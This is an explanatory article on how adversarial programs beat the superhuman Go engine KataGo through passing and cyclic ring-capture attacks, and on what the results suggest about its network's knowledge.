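# What adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs show about what their networks know

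## How KataGo learns, and what knowing the aim of Go could mean

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go. David Wu released it in 2019, and its later versions play far better than the best human professionals. Yet they lose to an opponent that ordinary amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It uses the cyclic attack, in which it leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring.

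Wang and colleagues call the program under attack the *victim* and the program that attacks it the *adversary*. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. So the adversary wins because of something particular to KataGo, not because it is better at Go.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, with winning as its main training signal. We could describe the resulting neural network as having learned the aim of Go, or as holding a very large stock of patterns that usually lead to wins. Choosing between these descriptions requires understanding how the training works and what "learning the aim" could mean, which takes a little knowledge of Go.

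### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Points are adjacent only along the grid lines, not diagonally. Adjacent stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points adjacent to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

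A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. No move may repeat an earlier board position. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor reduce the game to ten short rules that leave nothing to the players' judgement, which makes them convenient for computers. Their rules use *area scoring*, in which a player gets one point for each of her stones and one for each point in a connected empty region that touches only her stones. White usually gets some extra points for moving second.

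These rules do not define safety, but the capture rule makes some groups safe. If a group encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, an attacker can never fill both. A stone played into one eye has no liberties and is removed immediately, because the group still has a liberty in the other eye. A group that has two eyes, or can always get them in time, is *alive*. A group that cannot avoid capture is *dead*, even while its stones are still on the board. When neither of two neighbouring enemy groups has two eyes, the players often race to fill each other's liberties, and the side that runs out first loses its stones.

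Human players usually stop early, agree on which stones are dead, and remove them before counting the score. Under the unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules, every stone left on the board counts, so a player who wants the points around a dead enemy group may have to capture it first.

"Alive" and "dead" are mostly forecasts about what good players would do next, but a computer can establish one kind of safety without a forecast. Under the rules KataGo implements, a group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. In 1976, David Benson published an algorithm for finding such groups. It discards every group that does not border at least two enclosed regions in which every empty point is a liberty of the group, then discards every region whose wall includes a discarded group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It is correct for groups of any shape,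 including rings. But most groups in the middle of a game are not pass-alive. They are safe only because their owner would answer an attack correctly, so a player must judge them by reading out the moves or recognising the kind of shape.

### The training loop

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo got from random play to superhuman strength in 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 processors, over about 4.2 million games. A neural network reads the position and produces several outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move. The *value head* gives an estimate of the chance of winning. A *tree search*, which explores sequences of moves under the guidance of both heads, then decides what to play. Training goes round in a loop:

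1. The current network plays both sides of a game, with a tree search before every move. KataGo picks among the moves at random, with a strong preference for those that the search explored most.
2. On a quarter of the turns the program runs a full search (600 positions at first, 1,000 later) and keeps the position as a training example. The remaining turns get a quick search of 100 or 200 positions and leave no example.
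3. At the end of the game the program counts the score by the rules and attaches the result to the examples.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy head reproduces how the search divided its effort among the moves and its value head predicts who won.
5. The new network plays 200 games against the old one and takes its place if it wins at least 100.

KataGo mixes deep and quick searches because its two heads have conflicting training requirements. A game of a few hundred moves gives the value head only one noisy data point, the winner, so that head benefits from many games played with little compute. The policy head learns little unless the search is deep enough to favor different moves from those the network would have played anyway.

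The central part of the quantity that training minimises is

$$L = 1.5\,\log\frac{1}{q} \;+\; \sum_{m} t_m \log\frac{1}{p_m} \;+\; 0.00003\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result. The sum runs over all possible moves, where $t_m$ is the share of the search's effort spent on move $m$ and $p_m$ is the probability that the policy head gave to that move. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. KataGo forces its search to try some unlikely moves in case one of them is good. Before using the shares $t_m$ as a training target, it subtracts these extra tries unless the move turned out to be good. Otherwise the policy head would learn to imitate the forced tries as well as the good moves.

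Other heads predict the opponent's reply, the final score and the *ownership* of each point, meaning which player holds it at the end of the game. Ownership helps training because it shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which the result alone does not. Without the ownership and score targets, a two-day test run needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wang and colleagues treat these outputs as aids to training that play no part in choosing moves. That seems right for ownership, but in Wu's account the search does use the predicted score.

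People often call KataGo's network a distillation of its search, meaning that it reproduces in one pass what the slower search worked out. This is accurate for the policy head, where one pass stands in for a search of up to a thousand positions. The value head learns mainly from the results of finished games, which the search affects only by choosing the moves. The exception in Wu's run is the 2.5% of positions where the program branches off to try an alternative move. There, the value head's target is the search's own estimate of the winning chance. Wang and colleagues give the same main targets for the policy and value heads of the networks they attacked.

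If the search misses a kind of move, the policy head learns to miss it too, and the next search, which relies on the policy head, starts with the same gap. The value head can go wrong in a different way, because its labels record who won when KataGo played both sides. If both copies wrongly judge a type of group to be safe, neither attacks it, the group survives, its owner wins, and the label reinforces the mistake. Training would correct this only if KataGo found the capture by chance, often enough for it to show up in the data.

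Wu did widen the range of positions in self-play. About 5% of games give Black free extra moves at the start, and another 5% contain a deliberately odd move early on. This was partly so that KataGo would see positions where both sides had played badly, as happens in the games of amateurs who use it for analysis. KataGo still plays both sides from these positions, though. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), KataGo's developers began starting some self-play games from hand-written cyclic-attack positions in December 2022. These made up 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Only results about networks from before that month are therefore strictly evidence about ordinary self-play.

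### What the search adds

The search builds a tree of positions one at a time. Each step, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down through positions already in the tree. At each of them it goes to the child $c$, a position one move later, with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the mean value of all positions examined so far from $c$ onwards, from the point of view of the player who is choosing. $P(c)$ is the *policy prior*, the probability that the policy head gives to the move leading to $c$. $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $c$, and the sum adds these numbers over all children $c'$ of $c$'s parent. The constant 1.1 sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A child with no playouts has no mean, so Wu gives it its parent's value minus a small penalty.

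The second term is a bonus that is proportional to the policy head's prior $P$ for a move and shrinks each time the search takes that move. If all moves had the same $V$, the playouts would divide among them roughly in proportion to $P$. A move with a very small prior therefore gets very few playouts, unless an early try makes it look good or the alternatives start to look bad.

When a playout leaves the tree, it adds one new position, which the network evaluates. The moves in each sequence follow the exact rules of Go. If a sequence captures a group, its stones are gone from every later position in that sequence, however the value head had evaluated the group. If a sequence ends with two passes, the program counts the score and uses the true result instead of an estimate. The search depends on the network for every unfinished position. In the middle of a game, hardly any sequence in the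 tree reaches two passes, so the search averages almost entirely estimates.

Search effort is usually measured in *visits*, the number of positions the search examines per move. With one visit, KataGo does no search and plays from the policy head alone. Wang and colleagues estimated how search affects the playing strength of the strongest network at the time of their experiments, which had been trained on some 57 million games over at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one such processor working for a day). With no search, this 2022 network plays like a weak professional. With 8 visits it would rank among the top 500 players in the world, and somewhere above 128 visits it passes every human. At 512 visits its estimated rating is more than 600 points above the top-ranked player's. These figures come from chains of matches between programs and depend on the assumption that if A is stronger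 than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by the sum of the two gaps. The adversary is a counterexample to that assumption, but there is no obvious reason to distrust the estimates for ordinary opponents.

A great deal of skill must then sit in the network itself, since one pass through it is enough for professional-level moves.

### Three senses of encoding the objective

The claim that such a network "encodes the objective" of Go can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

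The weakest is *direction*. A network has it if its outputs point towards winning: given its own estimates, it favours the moves that raise the chance of a win. KataGo's training gives good grounds to expect direction. The value head's target is the result of the game, and the policy head copies a search that looks for high expected results. There is a qualification, because the search does not maximise winning alone. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and to this Wu adds a smaller term for the margin,

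$$0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin in points, $x_0$ the margin that the network predicts when the search begins, and $b$ the width of the board. On a full-size board, ten points more than expected add about 0.12, the same as a rise of six percentage points in the chance of winning. So KataGo has a genuine second aim, which Wu gave it to make it more useful for analysis and handicap games. It cannot account for the loss of a large ring of stones, however, since that costs points as well as the game.

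A network can have direction and still lose badly, just as a person who wants to win can miscount. *Accuracy* is a stricter condition, which requires the network's estimates to track the true result in any legal position. If $v^*(s)$ is the result from position $s$ when both sides play perfectly, an accurate value head gives a figure near 1 where $v^*(s)$ is a win and near 0 where it is a loss, in odd positions as well as common ones. No program fully achieves this. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, nobody can compute perfect play, and Wang and colleagues assume that every victim has weak spots somewhere. An error that only forty moves of exact reading would expose is therefore unsurprising, but one that an amateur sees at a glance needs explaining.

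Before the attacks, there was a reasonable argument that self-play should leave few obvious errors. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and in practice an easy trick tends to disappear during training because one copy of the network finds it and the other learns to counter it. But the proofs apply only to the idealised versions, and in practice the copies have to find the trick first. Even 57 million games cover almost none of the positions that a hostile opponent could create.

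*Computation* concerns how the network arrives at its estimates. A network encodes the objective in this sense if it works out the consequences of a position from the facts that decide them, such as which stones connect, how many liberties each group has and whose turn it is. Benson's algorithm works this way, and so does counting liberties in a race. A network can instead recognise a shape that usually goes with a certain outcome. The difference is one of degree, for two reasons. First, some of the computation takes place before the network starts, because its input already marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture by an unbroken series of threats, and pass-alive areas. A network that misjudges a group with two liberties does so even though the input marks every stone of that group as having two. Second, a network has a fixed number of layers and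 can take only so many steps. In the largest network of Wu's 19-day run, 20 blocks of layers can carry information roughly forty points along a chain of stones, and only a handful of layers carry it further, by pooling the whole board into averages and maxima. Beyond some length of chain or depth of reading, such a network has to approximate.

### Cached pattern knowledge and what it predicts

*Cached pattern knowledge*, as opposed to computation, is a store of links from features of the board to moves and estimates. Training put these links in place because they predicted results in self-play, and the network applies them without working out afresh whether they hold. It stores conclusions rather than whole positions, because almost every position after the opening is new. The features may be quite abstract, such as "a large group with plenty of space around it", and the store may be good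 enough to beat any human. Cached pattern knowledge is compatible with direction and with high accuracy on the positions that self-play produces, but it does not guarantee accuracy on any others.

Three kinds of experiment can help tell these readings apart: testing the network on positions unlike those in its training, giving it more search, and retraining it on positions it gets wrong.

| Reading | Unfamiliar positions | More search | Retraining on the failures |
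|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Moves that make sense as attempts to win, given the network's estimates, even when those estimates are wrong | Play improves as soon as the estimates do | Better estimates are enough; the targets of training can stay as they are |
| Accuracy | No more errors than in familiar positions that need equally deep reading | Modest gains everywhere, with no special class of position to repair | Little to repair |
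| Computation | Errors grow with the length of the calculation, whatever the shape | Errors fade steadily as the search takes over part of the calculation | One repair carries over to every size, place and arrangement of the same problem |
| Cached patterns | Confident errors where a position resembles a familiar type but differs in the point that decides it | Little help until the search reaches positions where the stored conclusion is right again | The repair covers the trained arrangements and close relatives; new variants still work |

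The entries for direction are compatible with the rest of the table. A network may aim at winning while holding its knowledge as cached patterns and failing on accuracy, so an experiment that confirms direction does not show how the network judges a group. The competing explanations are computation and cached patterns, and their predictions are less clear-cut than they look in a table.

If a new variant of an attack still works after the network has trained on older ones, that is evidence that the network relies on cached patterns. But a network may also fail to learn a general procedure because it saw too few examples, or examples that were too similar, and 0.08% of games is a small share. Training on many varied failures would be a fairer test. Both readings predict that more search will help somewhat, so only the form of the improvement can distinguish them. Errors could decline steadily,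 or the program could keep failing until it searches deeply enough to see the capture.

A faulty calculation could also explain errors confined to one shape, which look like the clearest sign of cached patterns. Suppose a network computed liberties by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours and adding them up. This could work well on a chain with two ends, but around a closed ring the counts might return to where they started and enter the sum twice, so the network would overestimate the group's liberties. It would then misjudge rings of every size while judging other groups correctly. In its games, it could look just like a network that had stored the conclusion "large surrounding groups are safe". Telling the two apart would require varying the ring stone by stone, or measuring what the network's layers do as the ring closes.

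## Programs trained to beat KataGo: the passing attack and the cyclic attack

Testing what KataGo's network has learned requires positions that self-play does not produce. To compose them by hand, a person would have to know in advance where the network is weak. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second program to find the weak spots, rewarding it only for beating KataGo. Every position it reaches comes from a legal game in which KataGo chose its own moves, so these positions can occur in real play.

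### What a win against one program measures

Game theorists measure the weakness of a fixed player by its *exploitability*: how much more its worst possible opponent gets against it than perfect play by both sides would give. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and a coin toss decides who plays Black. Perfect play then gives each side 0 on average. If $u(a,b)$ is the average result of player $a$ against player $b$, the exploitability of $b$ is

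$$\mathrm{Expl}(b)=\max_a u(a,b)$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an adversary that wins a share $w$ of its games averages $w-(1-w)=2w-1$. The victim's exploitability is the highest average score that any possible opponent can achieve against it, so it is at least $2w-1$. A 97% win rate therefore means an exploitability of at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1.

The true value could be higher, because training may have missed a better opponent. A high win rate therefore proves that the program has a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the adversary's training got stuck. For the same reason, a low win rate against a defended program doesn't prove that the program is safe.

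Exploitability is also an imperfect measure of blind spots. KataGo's exploitability could be close to 1 simply because a perfect player would presumably beat it nearly every time by playing better Go. Besides a high win rate, Wang and colleagues therefore require that the adversary take little compute to train and run, which rules out simply training KataGo for longer than the victim. Its wins should also show *non-transitivity*, meaning that it beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. The passing adversary described below, for example, lost to a Go novice by more than 250 points, according to the game records in *Human games*.

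Given the theory of the time, such cycles were unexpected in a program as strong as KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players get better. On that view, self-play might cycle through strategies early in training, but a superhuman program should lose only to other very strong ones.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues call their training method *victim-play*. The adversary repeatedly plays against a victim whose network never changes. The adversary learns from these games much as KataGo learns from self-play, except that it keeps training examples only from its own turns. If it also trained on the victim's turns, its policy head would learn to imitate the victim.

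The attacker may run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but may not look at its parameters. Anyone with a copy of an open-source or commercial Go program could do at least this much. The adversary therefore starts from random parameters instead of a copy of KataGo's. Its network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's 2022 network, and needs about 1/48 as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

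A random network loses every game against a strong opponent, which would normally leave it nothing to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who ends up holding each point, help because they provide information even in lost games. The researchers also used a *curriculum*, a sequence of victims of increasing strength. These victims were *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during KataGo's training and published by its developers. The adversary starts against a weak checkpoint and moves on to the next once its win rate passes a threshold. After it reaches the strongest network, the curriculum can continue by giving that network more search.

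The adversary also needs a different kind of tree search. In self-play, KataGo's search can use its own network to anticipate the opponent, because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would plan for an opponent that plays like the adversary. In *adversarial tree search*, the program handles the two players' turns differently:

1. At a position where the adversary is to move, it chooses a branch by KataGo's usual formula.
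2. At a position where the victim is to move, it runs the victim's network and draws a move at random, with the probabilities that the victim's policy head gives.
3. When it computes averages and visit counts, it ignores unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The values therefore come from positions where the adversary is to move, the only kind in its training examples.

This search can select a move that would be terrible against a sensible opponent. If the victim's policy head gives almost no probability to the reply that refutes the move, the search rarely explores that reply.

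Sampling in this way exactly models a victim that plays without search, except that the basic version leaves out KataGo's averaging of the policy over rotated and mirrored boards. It underestimates a victim that does search. The researchers also built a *recursive* version that runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They used the basic version for their main results, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

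Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind had described a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). Computing a program's exact exploitability requires searching the entire game tree, so they used search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to approximate the worst case. In games small enough to check, the results converged to the true exploitability, but Go is too large for this check. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained opponent won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained similarly to KataGo, when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

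The strength of that replica is uncertain because it was private and nobody had tested it against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly, using chains of results between other programs. Their estimates range from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to an earlier DeepMind program in 2016. The attack on the replica already showed that a program trained against a frozen victim can beat a strong Go program, but it did not settle whether a clearly superhuman program would lose the same way.

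### The passing attack

Wang and colleagues first attacked the 2022 network, which played without search. They trained their adversary against six checkpoints in turn, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took roughly 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the compute used to train the 2022 network.

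The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over much of the rest, where KataGo surrounds them. A human would consider the scattered stones dead and the game already decided in KataGo's favour. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty regions around the scattered stones count for neither player because they touch both colours. The adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no KataGo stones.

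The scoring in these games was slightly more forgiving than that, since it removed enemy stones inside pass-alive groups before counting. KataGo ended an easily won game too early. It would have won by playing on until its groups were pass-alive, or by capturing the scattered stones.

In a sample of 250 games, the victim passed and lost in 247 and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After the victim's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although the adversary was one pass away from winning by about 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score well in the same games, with a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for the victim. A small network can therefore learn to judge these positions if its training includes them.

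### Did KataGo merely pass as people do?

One objection to the passing attack is that KataGo did nothing wrong. If it had learned to stop playing early, as people do, or if its settings made it stop early, the adversary would have won on a technicality.

The settings do not support this. KataGo has optional features for playing with people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game looks finished and another that proposes which stones are dead. Wang and colleagues turned them off, and they ran most of their games under a command for matches between programs, which does not offer such features. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input and had trained under many combinations of them, so it had the chance to learn when passing early is safe and when it loses.

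How much the network trained under these rules is less clear. David Wu estimated that they made up a few percent of the training data. The figure rises to 10% or perhaps 20% if it includes rule sets that differ only in ways that don't affect the passing attack, such as how they treat self-capture and repeated positions. No other combination of rules was more common. Even 3% of the network's 57 million training games would be about 1.7 million, so a shortage of games under these rules is a poor explanation for the failure. Few of those games, however, can have contained a board with many hopeless stones.

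The objection does not excuse the loss, since KataGo was playing under the rules it had been given. But the loss does not settle what its network knows about scoring. The rules in its input might have little effect on the network's play. Or the network might have learned that passing with a large lead is safe, because in self-play the boards on which players pass are nearly always settled. In that case, it responds to the scoring rule in familiar positions and fails only when the usual signs of a finished game are misleading. Wang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, conjecturing that the adversary's games are too different from self-play.

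Tests with simpler opponents support this. The researchers wrote one program that plays random legal moves and another that plays random moves near the edge. Both pass whenever passing would win. An earlier KataGo checkpoint, playing without search, lost every game to both programs. The 2022 network did much better, though it still lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge player. Yet the trained passing adversary, which beat the 2022 network almost every time, won only about 22% of its games against the earlier checkpoint. A network that calculated the score under the given rules would have been safe from all these opponents. What triggered a premature pass changed during training, which fits a collection of learned cues better than a calculation. A cleaner test would keep the boards the same, switch the scoring rule in the network's input, and see whether the probability of passing changes.

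The passing attack fails once the victim uses even a little search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. When the victim used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. With the recursive search, which models the victim correctly, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit a victim using 32 or more visits. Search presumably protects the victim because it only has to look two moves ahead, to the victim's own pass and the adversary's reply, to get the true score from KataGo's code. The passing attack is therefore evidence about what the network contains without search.

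The victim estimated that it was 134 points ahead, and passing would be a good way to win with that lead. Its pass is therefore also evidence of an error in its estimate rather than in its goal.

### A defence, and the weakness it added

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass too early. After each search, the modified program removes passing from its options unless it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. This is the area that its pass-alive groups enclose so tightly that no enemy stones could live there. The program also may not play inside that territory, because without the option to pass it might fill in its own eyes.

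The passing adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the defended victim. The defense made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits. Two equal players would rarely produce a result as lopsided as either of these, and the gap corresponds to about 30 rating points, though Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong.

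The defence also created a new weakness. In a *seki*, neighbouring groups share their last liberties, and whichever side fills one of them loses its stones. Both players should therefore leave a seki alone and pass when they have nothing else to do. The defended victim usually isn't allowed to pass. In an example from Wang and colleagues, unmodified KataGo passes with Black and goes on to win by 8.5 points. The defended version has to play into the seki, and White captures its stones and wins by 25.5 points.

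The researchers discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from the parameters of an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random ones. It regularly set up seki positions to beat the defended victim, but it lost to the unmodified version. The failure came entirely from the rule added on top of KataGo's network. Wins against a modified program may therefore reveal only a fault in the modification, unless the same adversary also beats the original.

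### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated their method against the defended victim, again starting from random parameters. The curriculum now had 28 stages. It began with an early 6-block checkpoint without search and went through ten later checkpoints to the 2022 network. It then increased that network's search in steps, mostly doublings, up to 131,072 visits. This training produced the original cyclic adversary.

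| Victim (2022 network) | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing defence | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Without it | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| With the passing defence | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Without it | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The games without the defence rule out another fault like the one with seki. At 4,096 visits the victim is far stronger than any human, and the adversary still won most of its games when the victim used many more visits. The adversary is not winning by looking further ahead, because it searches far less than the victim. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more did not help.

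Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days and about a million games. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train the victim, although it is less than 2% of the number of games. The share of compute is higher because the curriculum ended with games against a victim that searches deeply, which take more compute. After 1,206 GPU-days, the adversary already won 94% of games against the defended victim at 4,096 visits.

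*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives the cost of the same adversary as 10% of the victim's compute. The estimate for the adversary did not change, but the one for KataGo went up from 15,881 GPU-days to 21,681. Wang and colleagues had presented the lower number as a minimum. They took the average cost of a training example in an earlier, documented stage of KataGo's training, and applied it to all the examples that came later. That stage had started with small, cheap networks. The later estimate uses only the part with large networks, which cost 5,451 GPU-days for 760.8 million examples. It also adds 25% because KataGo had since begun to search more deeply in self-play. With the number of examples in millions,

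$$6730+(2898.8-1229.4)\times1.25\times\frac{5451}{760.8}\approx 21{,}681$$

where 6,730 GPU-days is the cost of the first 1,229.4 million examples. The 10% figure is probably closer to the truth, though it still depends on rough assumptions about what each example cost.

### How the adversary arrived at rings

Wang and colleagues did not steer the adversary towards rings, because they did not know that Go programs had trouble with them until after they had trained it. To see how the strategy developed, a Go expert on the team looked at five games against each of four victims at about ten points in training.

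Early in training, the adversary won by various captures with no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it was consistently beating the 2022 network playing without search, using one clear strategy. It lured the victim into forming one large group with few liberties and surrounded it with stones that the victim could have captured on its next move. The victim often filled one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary then captured everything. The large group was sometimes a ring but usually was not. This strategy almost never won against a victim with 4,096 visits.

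By about 270 million training steps, the adversary was using mostly rings. It didn't start to regularly beat the victim that used a lot of search until nearly 500 million steps, when it won with rings whose fate was settled several moves before they were captured. The final version was trained for 545 million steps.

Without search, KataGo's network also misjudged large groups that were not rings. Those positions had many stones under immediate threat, which may have caused the errors. But the network could have a wider weakness that search is least able to correct when a group closes into a ring, rather than a single faulty calculation that goes wrong only for rings.

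As the adversary got better against strong networks, it got worse against the weak early 6-block checkpoint. The expert guessed that the weak network was no better at detecting the danger, but made many cautious moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the large group. Human beginners also play cautiously when ahead. If the guess is right, KataGo lost some accidental protection as it learned which defensive moves were unnecessary in self-play.

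### A game, and a race to capture

The expert also studied one typical win. The victim played Black with 1,600 visits and the passing defence. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group that was dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and left KataGo the centre. At move 74 it started to surround the black stones that enclosed its square, and it tightened the circle for more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, Black could have saved those stones with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might find. After that it was too late, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

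In each of ten games that the adversary lost, it had built a ring or something one stone short of one. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but failed to. One reason was that its search assumes the victim plays without search and so will probably leave the ring in danger. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. Most of the moves it used to do so were also normal ways to finish off a won game, so these games do not show that KataGo recognised the threat.

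A small constructed position shows what there was to recognise. X marks Black's ring, O marks White's stones, and every other symbol marks an empty point. Black cannot capture the outer white stones because they are connected to living groups elsewhere.

```
O O O O O O O O
O 1 2 3 4 5 6 O
O X X X X X X O
O X a O O b X O
O X O e O O X O
O X O O O O X O
O X X X X X X O
O O O O O O O O
```

The ring has eight liberties. Six are outside it, at 1 to 6, and it shares the other two, a and b, with the white group inside. That group's three liberties are a, b and its single eye, e. Neither side can currently make two eyes, so one must capture the other. White needs eight moves to capture the ring, while Black needs three to capture the group inside, at a, b and then e, which becomes legal once it is the group's last liberty.

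Black can therefore safely play elsewhere for a while as White fills the outside points in order. To show when Black has to start capturing, the table traces the race from two moments, listing the ring's liberties first and then the inner group's.

| Move | Black starts after White's third outside move | Black starts after White's fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Before Black's first move | 5 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
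| Black plays a | 4 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| White fills an outside point | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Black plays b | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| White fills an outside point | 1 and 1 | White captures the ring |
| Black plays e | Black captures the inner group | |

Black can ignore White's first two outside moves but must answer the third. If White plays a fourth before Black answers, the ring is lost, and waiting does not help. White can fill the remaining outside points and then a and b, because the eye keeps the inner group alive in the meantime. The whole 36-point area then belongs to White.

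To judge such a race, a player has to know which liberties the groups share and which group has an eye, as well as how many liberties each has. Suppose the inner group had no eye and shared all three of its liberties with the ring, which had five more outside. The count would still be eight against three, and Black would still have to start after White's third move to win. But if Black waited until after White's fourth move, the result would now be seki instead of the ring's capture. Once Black fills one shared liberty and White fills the last outside one, two shared liberties remain. Whichever side fills one of them will be captured, so neither does, and Black's ring survives.

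People learn to read races like this early on, and they often have a simpler defense. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that a human defender could capture the inner group before the ring is in danger, since that group has few liberties and cannot escape. In real games Black may also be able to capture some of the surrounding stones or connect the ring to another group.

The example is harder for KataGo's network in one respect, because the network's input marks liberties only up to three, but in the diagram Black has to act when the ring has five. By the time the ring is down to three and gets its first mark, it can no longer be saved. To choose the right move without search, the network has to count past three liberties, around a chain of 18 stones, and compare the result with the situation inside the ring. Search can correct a wrong choice, but if Black keeps playing elsewhere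 after White's third outside move, the capture is ten moves away, counting both sides. Until a line of search gets that far, it depends on the value head to detect that the ring is in trouble.

The same arithmetic applies to a long chain with two ends, which can have as many liberties as a ring and be in as close a race. Difficulty with counting could explain why the network misjudges large groups in general, but not why the adversary ended up relying on closed ones. Explaining that requires comparing a ring with an almost identical group that has a gap in it.

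## What more search repairs and what it leaves

In the ring diagram, Black loses the race by starting one move too late, when the capture can still be ten moves away. With unlimited search, KataGo would search through those moves and never make a mistake. To find out how much search KataGo needs in practice, researchers kept its network fixed and varied the number of visits.

A small amount of search fixes some failures. The scripted opponents, such as the one that plays random moves near the edge, did poorly against the 2022 network once it had 4 visits, and the passing adversary could no longer exploit it at 32 visits. The cyclic attack still works against far more search.

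### Results at a million visits and beyond

Wang and colleagues ran the original cyclic adversary, using 600 visits, against the 2022 network at one million and ten million visits per move. The adversary won 41 of 50 games (82%) at one million visits and 36 of 50 (72%) at ten million. With so few games, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. At 4,096 visits, where the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games, the interval is 96% to 98%.

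The drop from 4,096 visits to a million is therefore real. The further drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, since two sets of 50 games often differ by that much. The whole of the last interval is above one half, though, so KataGo most likely still loses the majority of these games at ten million visits, about 76 times as much search as any victim used during the adversary's training.

KataGo is not normally run at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, used 80,000 visits per move when it beat leading professionals. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split the search into 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a given number of visits, more threads usually make a program weaker, so a single-threaded search of ten million visits might have done somewhat better.

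*Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The margins are large both ways because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so the result depends almost entirely on whether KataGo notices the trap in time.

### Where the 128-visit threshold comes from

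These results matter because KataGo is far stronger than any human at such settings. But nobody measured that directly for the 2022 network. The estimate that it becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits comes from a chain of comparisons on the Elo scale, where a player rated $d$ points above another should win a share

$$w=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of their games. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues reasoned as follows:

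1. ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They assumed that it would win at least 90% against the top-ranked player, whose rating was 3,845, and so put it at about 4,245.
2. ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395.
3. The best network from KataGo's original 2019 run was about equal to that version when both used 1,600 visits. They assumed that it would also be equal at 80,000.
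4. Reducing that KataGo network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, which leaves 3,561.
5. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against it, a deficit of about 823 points. Its own rating without search is therefore about 2,738.
6. Adding search to the 2022 network raises this by 325 points at 8 visits, to 3,063, and by 1,762 points at 512 visits, to 4,500.

KataGo's rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time its visits double. If that holds between the last two figures, the 2022 network overtakes the best human at about 77 visits and reaches a rating of about 4,020 at 128 visits.

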